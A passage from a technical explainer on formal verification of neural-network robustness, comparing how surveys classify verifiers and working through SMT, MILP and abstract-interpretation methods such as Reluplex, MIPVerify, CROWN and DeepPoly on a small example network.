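Their second division separates deterministic from probabilistic methods. Deterministic methods are always sound, while probabilistic methods may wrongly verify an input, but only with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. The main probabilistic methods verify a smoothed classifier, which bases its answer on many copies of the input with random noise added. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which can give different answers from the original network.

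This adds a large group of methods that the 39 works leave out. At the time of the survey, only methods for smoothed classifiers worked on ImageNet, a collection of large photographs, and they gave no useful guarantee there for L-infinity perturbations. Deterministic methods for general networks worked only on smaller images. The tighter ones could verify networks for CIFAR-10, and some looser ones could verify networks for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

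Li and colleagues also compare the methods' running time and tightness. For a network with l layers of w neurons, interval bounds take time on the order of l·w², and DeepPoly-type bounds take l·w³. Many complete methods can take 2^(l·w) in the worst case. Looser methods are generally faster. They rank polyhedral and dual bounds as equally tight when both start from the same hidden-layer bounds.

The drawback of this approach is its narrower view of specifications. The definitions assume a norm ball around an example, and scale is measured by the largest image dataset on which a method has worked, so methods that are good at proving properties of small control networks over wide input ranges get little credit.

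Urban and Miné also classify methods first by completeness. They divide complete methods into those that use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logic with arithmetic, those that use MILP, and others. They divide incomplete methods into abstract interpretation and others. Their background is in verifying ordinary software, especially for aircraft, and they discuss abstract interpretation as a general theory that can also describe SMT solving and model checking.

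That background leads them to examine whether a method's guarantees hold for the network as a computer runs it, a question the other schemes largely leave aside. Complete methods typically model the network in exact real arithmetic and ignore rounding, so their guarantees may not hold when it runs. DeepPoly's bounds are designed to account for rounding errors even though the method is incomplete, so a method can be stronger on this criterion while being weaker on completeness.

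The two "other" categories are less informative. The one for complete methods contains ReluVal, which splits the input region, and NNV, which tracks exact sets of values. The one for incomplete methods contains dual methods, semidefinite programming and simulation, which have little in common mathematically.

### Where the surveys disagree

Reluplex, MIPVerify and DeepPoly have the following places in the four schemes.

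| Survey | Reluplex | MIPVerify | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Input-pattern; SAT/LP encoding; constraint reasoning and iterative refinement | L1, L2 and L-infinity; MILP encoding; constraint reasoning | L-infinity; abstract interpretation; interval arithmetic, linear approximation and iterative refinement |
| Liu and colleagues | Search with optimisation | Primal optimisation | Reachability, as part of the ERAN toolkit |
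| Li and colleagues | Complete and deterministic; extended simplex method | Complete and deterministic; MILP solver | Incomplete and deterministic; linear relaxation with polyhedra |
| Urban and Miné | Complete; SMT | Complete; MILP | Incomplete; abstract interpretation |

These three are fairly easy to place, but DLV, a tool for checking image classifiers, is harder. Meng and colleagues put it under discretisation because it replaces the input region with finitely many points. Liu and colleagues put it under search with reachability because it looks for adversarial inputs layer by layer, and Urban and Miné put it under SMT because it uses the solver Z3. All three descriptions are correct because each survey classifies DLV by a different part of the tool.

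Disagreements about completeness are more serious because they concern what a verdict means. Liu and colleagues call Sherlock incomplete, while Urban and Miné list it as complete. Meng and colleagues list DeepPoly among the methods that achieve complete verification through refinement, but the other surveys treat it as incomplete.

For DeepPoly, the difference depends on what counts as the method. A single pass of its bounds is incomplete, but a larger procedure can use the same bounds and split the problem repeatedly until it reaches a verdict. NNV offers both an exact and an approximate analysis, so the tool's name alone doesn't show whether a result came from a complete method. Completeness is better treated as a property of a particular algorithm and its settings.

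This distinction matters more for tools that combine complete and incomplete methods. For example, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a version of β-CROWN that uses fast, incomplete bounds within a complete branch-and-bound procedure.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys cover a wider range of methods but do not share a classification scheme. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, sort 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 into eight categories. Three are close to the older families: reachability and over-approximation, SMT with abstraction and refinement, and integer programming. The other five are model checking, runtime verification, shielding, control barrier functions and risk verification.

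Several of these additions concern a whole system in operation. Runtime verification monitors a system while it runs, and shielding replaces an unsafe action before it takes effect. Neither requires proof in advance that a network gives the right answer throughout a region. Newcomb and Ochoa looked for work on safety-critical applications and excluded papers on cybersecurity, so their selection differs from that of a survey built around adversarial examples.

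*Model checking deep neural networks* (2025) compares 12 approaches by their formal model of the network, specification language and checking algorithm. Five of them represent the network as a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols and moves between a fixed number of states. Some of the 12 deal with recurrent networks, which process sequences, or binarised networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1. None of the 12 appears among the 39 works that Meng and colleagues survey, although both surveys use model checking as their framework.

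The review covers specifications that fit neither of the two usual labels. Several approaches use temporal logic, which can express requirements that something must always hold or must eventually happen. This is useful for a network that acts repeatedly, because a single input region and output requirement may not describe the desired behaviour.

*A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks* (Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder, 2025) covers verification together with abstraction techniques that aim to make larger networks feasible to verify. An abstraction can change the network itself. For example, CEGAR-Marabou, one of the 39 earlier works, merges neurons so that each hidden layer has at most four, then verifies the smaller network. Meng and colleagues place CEGAR-Marabou in the same family as DeepPoly, although DeepPoly keeps every neuron and approximates its values.

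Papers on new tools still tend to use the simplest division, between complete and incomplete verifiers. *E-Globe* (2026) puts DeepPoly in the incomplete group, along with gradient-based attacks, which aren't verifiers in the sense used here. The paper's own tool bounds the smallest margin from both sides. A positive lower bound proves robustness, and a negative upper bound gives a counterexample. The tool is formally incomplete, so it shares a label with methods that often return "unknown" and with attacks that never prove robustness, even though it reaches a verdict on nearly all the problems in the paper's experiments.

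## How do logic solvers and integer programs verify a network?

SAT/LP and MILP methods encode the whole verification question as constraints and pass them to a solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values satisfying every constraint. These encodings are exact for ReLU networks, so methods that use them can be complete. The main difficulty is running time, and much of the progress since 2017 has come from reducing the number of cases the solver must try.

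### Writing a network as a formula

A logical encoding combines the network's equations, one either-or for each ReLU, and the opposite of the property. For the running example it reads:

```
-1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1
-1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 - x2
(z1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0)  or  (z1 > 0 and h1 = z1)
(z2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0)  or  (z2 > 0 and h2 = z2)
h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5
```

The last line is the constraint that the margin is zero or less. Choosing one side of each either-or leaves only linear constraints, and the four choices are the four sign cases worked out earlier. h1 + h2 is at most 2 in every case, which contradicts the last line. The answer is UNSAT, so the network is robust on the square.

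A SAT solver handles only true-or-false variables, so it cannot check linear constraints like these. An SMT solver combines a SAT engine with a theory solver. The SAT engine chooses one option in each either-or condition, and the theory solver checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. Researchers call this arrangement DPLL(T), where DPLL comes from the names of the four inventors of the underlying search method and T stands for "theory".

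General SMT solvers performed poorly on networks. Katz and colleagues tested four of them and the commercial solver Gurobi on eight simple queries about two of the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Z3 and CVC4 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds. Every query had a solution, so the test measured how quickly a tool finds an example and gives little evidence of how well it proves that none exists. Reluplex also had an advantage because it used floating-point arithmetic, which is faster than the exact arithmetic the SMT solvers used.

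### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and changes these values until each one lies in its permitted range. The variables on the left of an equation are computed from those on the right, so only the right-hand variables can change directly. To change a left-hand variable, the algorithm rearranges the equation to move it to the right, a step called a pivot.

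Reluplex stores each ReLU as a pair of variables, its input z and its output h, and temporarily allows h to differ from max(0, z). The fragile version of the running example, with 1.95 in place of 2.5, shows how this works. Let s = h1 + h2, so a violation requires s ≥ 1.95. All values start at zero.

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | s | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
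| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s is below 1.95 |
| Pivot to h1 = s − h2, set s to 1.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 | h1 differs from ReLU(z1) |
| Pivot to x2 = z1 − x1, set z1 to 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 | 1.95 | −1.95 | 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 | x2 is above 1 |
| Pivot to x1 = z1 − x2, set x2 to 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.95 | −0.05 | 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 | None |

The point (0.95, 1) is a counterexample with a margin of zero. Reluplex found it without first deciding whether either neuron is active.

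Some choices of pivot can lead to a loop of repairs. If the algorithm had solved for x1 instead of x2 when it repaired z1, it could have reached x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.95. There z2 is 0.05, so h2 must rise to 0.05, which lowers h1 to 1.90 and breaks the first pair. Lowering z1 to match raises z2 to 0.10 and breaks the second pair again. Reluplex escapes such loops by counting the repairs to each ReLU and splitting it into an active and an inactive case once the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment.

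Reluplex also tightens the variables' ranges during the search, which can make splitting unnecessary. In the robust version of the example, h1 and h2 are each at most 2. A violation requires a sum of at least 2.5, so each would have to be at least 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so both neurons would have to be active, leaving only that case to check. In that case h1 + h2 equals 2·x1, which cannot exceed 2, so no violation is possible.

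Reluplex needed 52,080 splits to prove property 3 for 42 aircraft networks, or about 1,240 per network. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 22, although each network has 300 ReLUs. When Reluplex reached a contradiction, it checked which split had caused it. For example, if the fifth of eight nested splits was responsible, it could undo the last three at once.

### What changed in Marabou

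Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses a different procedure, DeepSoI, by default. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the ReLUs into a single cost. In the second row of the table above, the cost would be 1.95, the difference between h1 and ReLU(z1). A partly random search then tries to lower the cost to zero, at which point every ReLU is correct and the values describe a real counterexample. If the search fails, Marabou splits the ReLU it estimates has the largest effect on the cost.

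Marabou 2.0 also recomputes the bounds on the neurons after every split, normally with the straight-line bounds of DeepPoly. Each split restricts the remaining problem, so neurons that were unstable at the start may become stable and need no split of their own. Marabou now records each split as a new limit on an existing variable instead of adding an equation, which cut the running time of its simplex engine by more than half.

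Marabou has an optional mode that passes the whole problem to Gurobi as a MILP, because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different problems. Meng and colleagues classify the 2019 version of Marabou as SAT/LP encoding. That label now covers only part of the tool, which also contains an abstract interpreter and a MILP encoder.

### Learning from contradictions

A search that only backtracks can run into the same contradiction many times. Conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in SAT solvers, prevents this by recording the cause of each contradiction as an extra constraint, or clause. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) brings the technique to network verification with a tool called NeuralSAT. NeuralSAT gives each hidden neuron a variable that is true if the neuron is active and false otherwise. Its theory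 solver uses linear programming and quickly computed bounds to test whether a violation is still possible.

On the running example, the search could go as follows:

1. Guess that neuron 1 is inactive. Then h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 2, so there is no violation. The argument used nothing about neuron 2, so the solver learns the clause "neuron 1 is active".
2. Guess that neuron 2 is inactive. Then h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 2, and the solver learns "neuron 2 is active".
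3. Both neurons must now be active, which limits h1 + h2 to 2. There are no guesses left to undo, so the answer is UNSAT.

Clauses become more useful when a contradiction involves only a few of many guesses. Duong and colleagues give an example in which the solver already has four rules: if neuron 1 is active, so is neuron 2; if neuron 2 is active, so is neuron 4; if neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active; and neurons 3 and 4 cannot both be active. Suppose the third guess made neuron 5 inactive and the sixth makes neuron 1 active. The rules then force neurons 3 and 4 to be active together, which is a contradiction. Tracing the rules backwards shows that only the guesses about neurons 1 and 5 caused it, so the solver adds the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active". It then returns directly to the third guess, where the new clause forces neuron 1 to be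 inactive.

In the largest network that Duong and colleagues tested, with 62,464 neurons, the learned clauses involved 16 neurons on average. The researchers point out that one such clause excludes 2^62,448 combinations of neuron states. That is only one in 65,536 of all combinations, and the solver may never have tried most of the excluded ones. The solver's measured performance is better evidence. On 60 deliberately hard image problems, NeuralSAT solved 58 with restarts and 38 without restarts. A restart discards all the guesses but keeps the learned clauses. The experiment did not include a version without clause learning, so it shows how much restarts add to clause learning but not how much clause learning contributes by itself.

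The comparison with Marabou does not isolate the effect of clause learning either. The 2021 version of Marabou and NeuralSAT each solved 184 of 186 problems on the small aircraft networks. NeuralSAT did much better on the larger image networks, but Marabou reported errors on one whole set of them, so clause learning was not the only difference.

Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* by adding a step that looks for newly stable neurons after each guess. In their worked example, fast bounds put one neuron's input between −0.16 and 0.9. Linear programming raises the lower limit to 0, so the neuron is stable and needs no guess. This step, parallel search and better restarts let their tool, VeriStable, solve 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT on their benchmarks.

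*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL and derives clauses from proofs. When Marabou finds a contradiction, it can produce a list of multipliers for the equations. Adding up the multiplied equations gives an equation that the variables' ranges cannot satisfy. PICID identifies the ranges used to derive this contradiction, traces them back to the guesses that led to them, and turns those guesses into a clause.

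A solver can also reuse clauses learned from one query in another. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) shows that this is safe when the new query concerns the same network and allows no inputs or outputs that the old one excluded. The method therefore suits a search for the largest safe radius, because clauses learned for one ball remain valid for every smaller ball around the same input.

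### The integer encoding and its constant M

A MILP encoding replaces each either-or with a variable a that must be 0 or 1, together with four inequalities. For the first neuron they are:

- h1 ≥ 0
- h1 ≥ z1
- h1 ≤ M·a1
- h1 ≤ z1 + M·(1 − a1)

M is a constant at least as large as the maximum absolute value of z1, and it gives the "big-M" encoding its name. If a1 is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h1 = z1. If a1 is 0, the first and third force h1 = 0. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that this type of encoding is exact whenever the bounds on the neuron's input are valid.

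The method is unsound if the constant is too small. With M = 0.9, neither h1 nor h2 could exceed 0.9, so the solver would compute an upper limit of 1.8 for h1 + h2. It would then classify the fragile version of the network as robust, since that version's limit is 1.95.

Too large a constant is safe but slow. A MILP solver begins with a relaxation in which a1 and a2 may take any value between 0 and 1, because it can solve that problem quickly. For a given z1, the third and fourth inequalities leave the most room when their right-hand sides are equal, and h1 can then rise to (z1 + M)/2. The same holds for h2. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, the relaxed program allows h1 + h2 to reach

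(z1 + z2)/2 + M = x1 + M ≤ 1 + M

The bound is 3 with M = 2, the smallest valid constant here, and 11 with M = 10. Both bounds are above 2.5, so the solver has to start fixing a1 and a2, and the value of M then determines how soon it can stop.

| What the solver has fixed | Bound with M = 2 | Bound with M = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 11 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | 2 | 6 |
| Neuron 1 inactive, neuron 2 inactive | Not needed | 0 |
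| Neuron 1 inactive, neuron 2 active | Not needed | 2 |
| Neuron 1 active | 3 | 7 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 active | 2 | 2 |

With M = 2, the solver can abandon the half of the search in which neuron 1 is inactive as soon as it computes a bound of 2. It solves five linear programs in total, compared with all seven when M = 10. In a larger network, abandoning a branch early can let the solver skip a huge number of cases.

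### Tight bounds in MIPVerify

MIPVerify gets much of its speed from this effect. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) replaces M with two numbers for each neuron, the lowest and highest values that its input can take in the region. To find them, MIPVerify starts with interval arithmetic. If that shows that the neuron is stable, the neuron needs no 0-or-1 variable. The tool solves linear programs to obtain tighter limits only for the remaining neurons.

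Tjeng and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributes to its speed, using a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and L-infinity changes of up to 0.1. The full method took 3.5 seconds per picture on average. Using linear programs from the start, without interval arithmetic, raised this to 7.8 seconds. When they replaced each neuron's two limits with a single M, the larger of the two in absolute value, the average rose to 4,598 seconds. About 97% of that time went into computing bounds, probably because the looser constraints also slowed the linear programs for later layers. The time for the final search also rose, from 0.08 seconds to 133.

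Verification time depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. In this classifier, an average of 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were unstable in the region around a picture. Another classifier with the same architecture but different training averaged 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds per picture to verify. The first classifier was faster to verify, possibly because its training method minimises a provable bound on the worst-case error.

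Finishing the search is useful because attacks miss some adversarial examples. One version of the faster classifier was trained to resist changes of up to 0.4. Under a strong gradient-based attack, it misclassified 39.2% of the test pictures, including those it misclassifies without any change. MIPVerify found that the true figure was 49.0% and proved the network robust on all the other pictures.

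### Integer variables do not remove the branching

The logical encoding at the start of this section needs one line per ReLU, and a MILP needs four inequalities per ReLU. For n ReLUs, the logical encoding grows to 2^n formulas only if someone writes out every combination, and the 0-or-1 variables of the MILP have the same 2^n combinations. Meng and colleagues compare the MILP with this written-out version when they write that MILP resolves the "branch explosion" of SAT/LP encoding, which they describe as a combination of 2^n formulas.

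The worst case therefore remains exponential. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that only unstable neurons need a 0-or-1 variable, but that the resulting problem is still NP-hard in general. MILP solvers are faster in practice when good bounds let them abandon most branches early.

The experiments fit this explanation. In the eight-query test by Katz and colleagues, Gurobi finished quickly whenever it could avoid splitting and otherwise timed out, according to its logs. Tjeng and colleagues reported that MIPVerify, with tighter bounds and far fewer 0-or-1 variables, found the nearest adversarial examples for digit classifiers 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from an earlier paper, so hardware differences may explain some of the gap.

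### Binarised networks and smooth activation functions

For an ordinary ReLU network, true-or-false variables describe only whether each neuron is active, so linear arithmetic is also needed to describe the neurons' values. In a fully binarised network, the weights and the neurons' outputs are all 1 or −1, so a purely Boolean formula can describe the whole computation.

Take a neuron with inputs b1, b2 and b3, each 1 or −1, and weights 1, 1 and −1. It outputs 1 if b1 + b2 − b3 is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. The sum of three terms that are each 1 or −1 is positive exactly when at least two of them are 1. If "true" stands for 1, the neuron's output is therefore true exactly when

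(b1 or b2) and (b1 or not b3) and (b2 or not b3)

A SAT solver can handle this encoding without a theory solver and without rounding errors. Neurons with more inputs need a longer formula that counts how many terms are 1. The encoding is exact only if the inputs are also binary. If the first layer takes real-valued pixel brightness, the verifier has to handle that layer with arithmetic or restrict the pixels to a finite set of values. The search can still take exponential time, because SAT is NP-complete. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites work by Narodytska and colleagues on verifying such networks.

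Sigmoid and tanh are smooth activation functions, and no finite set of linear cases can reproduce them exactly. The sigmoid is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If z lies between 0 and 2, the straight line between the curve's endpoints is a valid lower bound, and the tangent at z = 1 is a valid upper bound:

0.5 + 0.190·z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.731 + 0.197·(z − 1), with rounded coefficients

A solver can work with these lines, but they allow outputs that the sigmoid doesn't produce for a given input. At z = 1 the output could be anything from about 0.69 to 0.73, although σ(1) is 0.731. A proof remains valid, but a violation that the solver reports may be spurious. Marabou 2.0 has a refinement mode for sigmoid and tanh that tightens the approximation, but a query can still end without a verdict. Functions made of straight pieces don't have this problem. MIPVerify, for instance, encodes the maximum of several values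 exactly, with one 0-or-1 variable for each value that could be the largest.

### How large a network can solvers handle?

The sizes below come from different experiments and are historical.

| Approach | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tools built on SMT solvers, before Reluplex | 10 to 20 hidden neurons | Meng and colleagues; Katz and colleagues |
| Reluplex | 300 ReLUs | Katz and colleagues |
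| Early MILP methods, from Sherlock's benchmarks | About 6,000 neurons | Meng and colleagues |
| MIPVerify | 107,496 ReLUs | Tjeng and colleagues |
| NeuralSAT | 62,464 neurons | Duong and colleagues |

A large network with a small region can be easier to verify than a small network with a large one, so results on different networks and regions do not rank the methods. Reluplex, for example, timed out on the large region of property 7. MIPVerify's largest network classified CIFAR-10 pictures. With a region that allowed each colour value to change by at most 8/255, the solver reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the pictures. However, the network misclassified 73% of the test pictures before any change, and these needed no proof.

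In 2025 and 2026, solvers mostly work as parts of larger tools. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, the leading verifiers no longer rely on a MILP or semidefinite encoding alone. The 2026 competition winner, alpha,beta-CROWN, mainly combines fast bounds with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that it still uses an integer program for smaller networks, after tightening the neuron limits by bound propagation. NeuralSAT came fourth in the competition, and Marabou did not take part.

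New work still builds on the older encodings. BaVerLy, from *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), uses MIPVerify's encoding to verify the balls around several pictures together, then separately checks any ball that appears not to be robust. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a Reluplex framework for convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

A solver alone can be enough for very small networks. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies Marabou to networks with a single layer of ten ReLUs, where it always reaches a verdict. Solvers can also support an UNSAT answer with a proof that a separate program checks. In experiments by Isac and colleagues, more than 99% of PICID's proofs passed this check. Proof size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based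 Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

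## How do layer-by-layer propagation and abstract interpretation bound the output?

Propagation methods push the whole input region through the network one layer at a time, then compare the resulting outputs with the requirement. Most compute an enclosure, which contains every output the network can produce from that region and usually some that it can't. They need no search, so they run much faster than the solvers, but they may return "unknown". How often this happens depends largely on how much information they keep about dependencies between neurons.

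### Interval arithmetic

The simplest enclosure is a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Suppose a neuron computes z = b + w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ..., where the v's are values from the previous layer with known ranges. The highest possible z takes the top of the range wherever the weight is positive and the bottom wherever it is negative:

highest z = b + Σ (positive w)·(highest v) + Σ (negative w)·(lowest v)

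A neuron's value before the ReLU, z, is lowest when each input with a positive weight is at its lower bound and each input with a negative weight is at its upper bound. Swapping these bounds gives the highest z. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between max(0, lowest z) and max(0, highest z).

In the running example, x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and the rules give:

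- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2.
- h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2.
- h1 + h2 lies between 0 and 4.

The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which does not prove robustness because it is negative. Every range in the list is exact except the last. h1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1), and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), so a total of 4 would require x2 to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval arithmetic allows this total because it does not track that both neurons depend on the same x2.

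Interval arithmetic can give a loose bound even where the ReLUs have no effect. On the smaller region used earlier, with x1 from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.25 to 0.25, both neurons are stable and the network is linear. Their inputs lie between 0.25 and 1.25, so interval arithmetic bounds h1 + h2 by 2.5 and the margin by 0, just short of a proof. The true maximum of h1 + h2 is 2. ReluVal avoids this loss by storing a linear expression in the inputs wherever it can, so it would find h1 + h2 = 2·x1 on the small region. On the full square, both ReLUs are unstable, so ReluVal replaces each with a plain range and the bound is 4 again.

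Li and colleagues count four matrix-vector products per layer for interval arithmetic, about the same order of work as running the network. It can therefore process networks for ImageNet photographs, although its bounds there are too loose to prove anything. Errors accumulate because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

The looseness also depends on the weights. Li and colleagues report that interval arithmetic can certify nearly as much as the tighter linear methods if developers train the network to have good interval bounds. Urban and Miné describe a supporting theorem by Baader and colleagues. For any continuous function, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on a region come arbitrarily close to the function's true range there. The theorem does not show how to train that network.

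### Straight lines around a ReLU

A linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence that intervals lose. Let z be the input of an unstable ReLU, with lower bound l < 0 and upper bound u > 0. The straight line between the endpoints of the ReLU's graph lies above the graph everywhere in between:

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

For a lower bound, any line a·z with a slope a between 0 and 1 is valid.

In the running example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting back to the inputs gives

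h1 + h2 ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The bound drops from 4 to 3 only because x2 cancels in the substitution. Putting z1 = 2 and z2 = 2 into the two lines separately would give 2 + 2 = 4 again. The bound of 3 guarantees only a margin of at least −0.5, so the verdict is still "unknown". The MILP solver with M = 2 also has a first bound of 3, because its relaxation has the same upper line.

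On smaller regions the extra precision is enough. In the L-infinity ball of radius ε around (0, 0), every bound shrinks in proportion to ε.

| Method | Upper bound on h1 + h2 | Robustness proved for |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4ε | ε below 0.625 |
| Upper lines with substitution | 3ε | ε below 0.833 |
| Exact analysis | 2ε | ε below 1.25 |

For a deeper network, the procedure works backwards from the margin, layer by layer, replacing each hidden neuron with its lower or upper line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function that never exceeds the margin in the region. Its minimum over an L-infinity ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. L1 and L2 balls use a different norm of the coefficients.

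The method needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw any lines. It gets them by treating each neuron as the output, so each additional layer requires a longer substitution. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), who introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, put the total computation on the order of m²·n³ for m layers of n neurons. Li and colleagues' figure, m·n³ in the same notation, omits the extra factor for depth.

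Methods of this type differ mainly in the slope of the lower line. Fast-Lin, Neurify and DeepZ give it the same slope as the upper line, a = u/(u − l). CROWN and DeepPoly use either 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the line and the ReLU, so the slope is 1 if the positive part of the range is longer and 0 if the negative part is longer. The two methods differ only when both parts are equally long, as in the running example. Zhang and colleagues' rule for CROWN then selects 1, while DeepPoly's rule, as Meng and colleagues give it, selects 0.

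Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on 100 test images per network. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified an average L-infinity radius of 0.00169, 26% larger than Fast-Lin's 0.00134, but took 17 seconds on average instead of 9. On a four-layer MNIST network, CROWN's average radius was 0.00997, 21% larger than Fast-Lin's. These radii are small, since one brightness step on a 255-step scale is 0.0039 and neither method's average on the CIFAR-10 network reached that.

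### Abstract interpretation and its shapes

Abstract interpretation is a general theory of approximating what a program can do. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in the late 1970s, and engineers already use it to check aircraft software. Applied to a neural network, it has four parts:

- An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes, that a computer can store compactly.
- Abstraction turns a set of values into a shape that contains it. In the running example, the possible pairs (h1, h2) fill a triangle, and abstraction with boxes gives 0 ≤ h1 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 2.
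- Concretisation goes the other way and returns every point in the shape. Here it includes (2, 2), which the network can't produce.
- A sound transformer is a rule for one layer. Given a shape, it returns another that contains every output the layer can produce from any point in the first.

If each layer has a sound transformer, applying the transformers in order gives a sound bound on the whole network. For boxes, the transformers are the rules of interval arithmetic. A feed-forward network has no loops, so one pass is enough. Ordinary programs do contain loops, and abstract interpretation then needs an operation called widening to stop the analysis running forever.

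A zonotope is a shape whose coordinates share common sources of variation. Each value is a constant plus multiples of symbols e1, e2, ..., which can each be anything from −1 to 1. In the running example x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2 with no loss at all. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, here z/2 and z/2 + 1, and adds a new symbol for the position between them:

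- h1 = 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3
- h2 = 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4
- h1 + h2 = e1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

The sum lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound matches the one from back-substitution because e2 cancels, just as x2 did. The lower bound is looser than a plain box would give, since neither h1 nor h2 can be negative.

General polyhedra, which can have any number of flat faces, are more precise but require much more computation. DeepPoly uses a restricted kind with only two linear constraints per neuron. With the lower slope set to 0, it bounds h1 + h2 between 0 and 3.

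| Domain | What it stores for each neuron | Range found for h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Two numbers | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | A constant and one coefficient per shared symbol | −1 to 3 |
| Restricted polyhedra (DeepPoly) | Two numbers and two linear expressions | 0 to 3 |
| No approximation | | 0 to 2 |

Li and colleagues give zonotopes the same order of running time as DeepPoly-type polyhedra but rank the polyhedra as tighter.

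Experiments mostly agree with that ranking. Urban and Miné report that AI2, the first tool to apply abstract interpretation to neural networks, used zonotopes to verify digit classifiers with up to 18,000 hidden neurons in under ten seconds on average. But zonotopes had less of an advantage over boxes on its largest CIFAR-10 networks. DeepZ was faster and more precise than AI2, largely because it had better transformers for the activation functions. DeepPoly was usually faster still and often more precise, on networks with up to 88,500 hidden neurons. A later GPU version of DeepPoly ran up to 170 times faster and handled 967,000 neurons. Work on zonotopes has continued, for example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026).

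### Bounds for sigmoid and tanh

The same method works for any activation function that fits between two straight lines. Sigmoid and tanh curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If a neuron's input is always positive, a tangent lies above the curve and the line between the endpoints lies below it, as in the earlier sigmoid example. If the input is always negative, the tangent lies below the curve and the line between the endpoints lies above it.

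A range that includes zero is harder to bound. CROWN draws the upper line from the left endpoint so that it is tangent to the curve on the positive side, and the lower line from the right endpoint so that it is tangent on the negative side. No simple formula gives the tangent points, so CROWN finds them by binary search.

For the sigmoid between −2 and 2, the upper line starts at height 0.119 and touches the curve near z = 0.92. With rounded coefficients, the bounds are

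0.881 + 0.204·(z − 2) ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.119 + 0.204·(z + 2)

The two lines are parallel here because the range is symmetric, and they are about 0.055 apart. DeepZ skips the search and uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two endpoints, which is 0.105. This puts its lines about 0.34 apart, roughly six times as far. Meng and colleagues describe this as trading precision for time. The time saved may be modest, since the search is a small part of the work. On six-layer CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues' method took 18% to 25% longer with tanh than with ReLU.

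### Optimising the slopes

Choosing the lower line with the smallest area is a reasonable default, but it can be the wrong choice for the quantity that matters. The margin in the running example doesn't show this, because it depends only on the upper lines. Consider instead q = h1 + h2 − x1, which a later neuron could compute if the network carries x1 forward. A lower bound on q uses the lower lines, and with the same slope a for both neurons it is

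q ≥ a·z1 + a·z2 − x1 = (2a − 1)·x1

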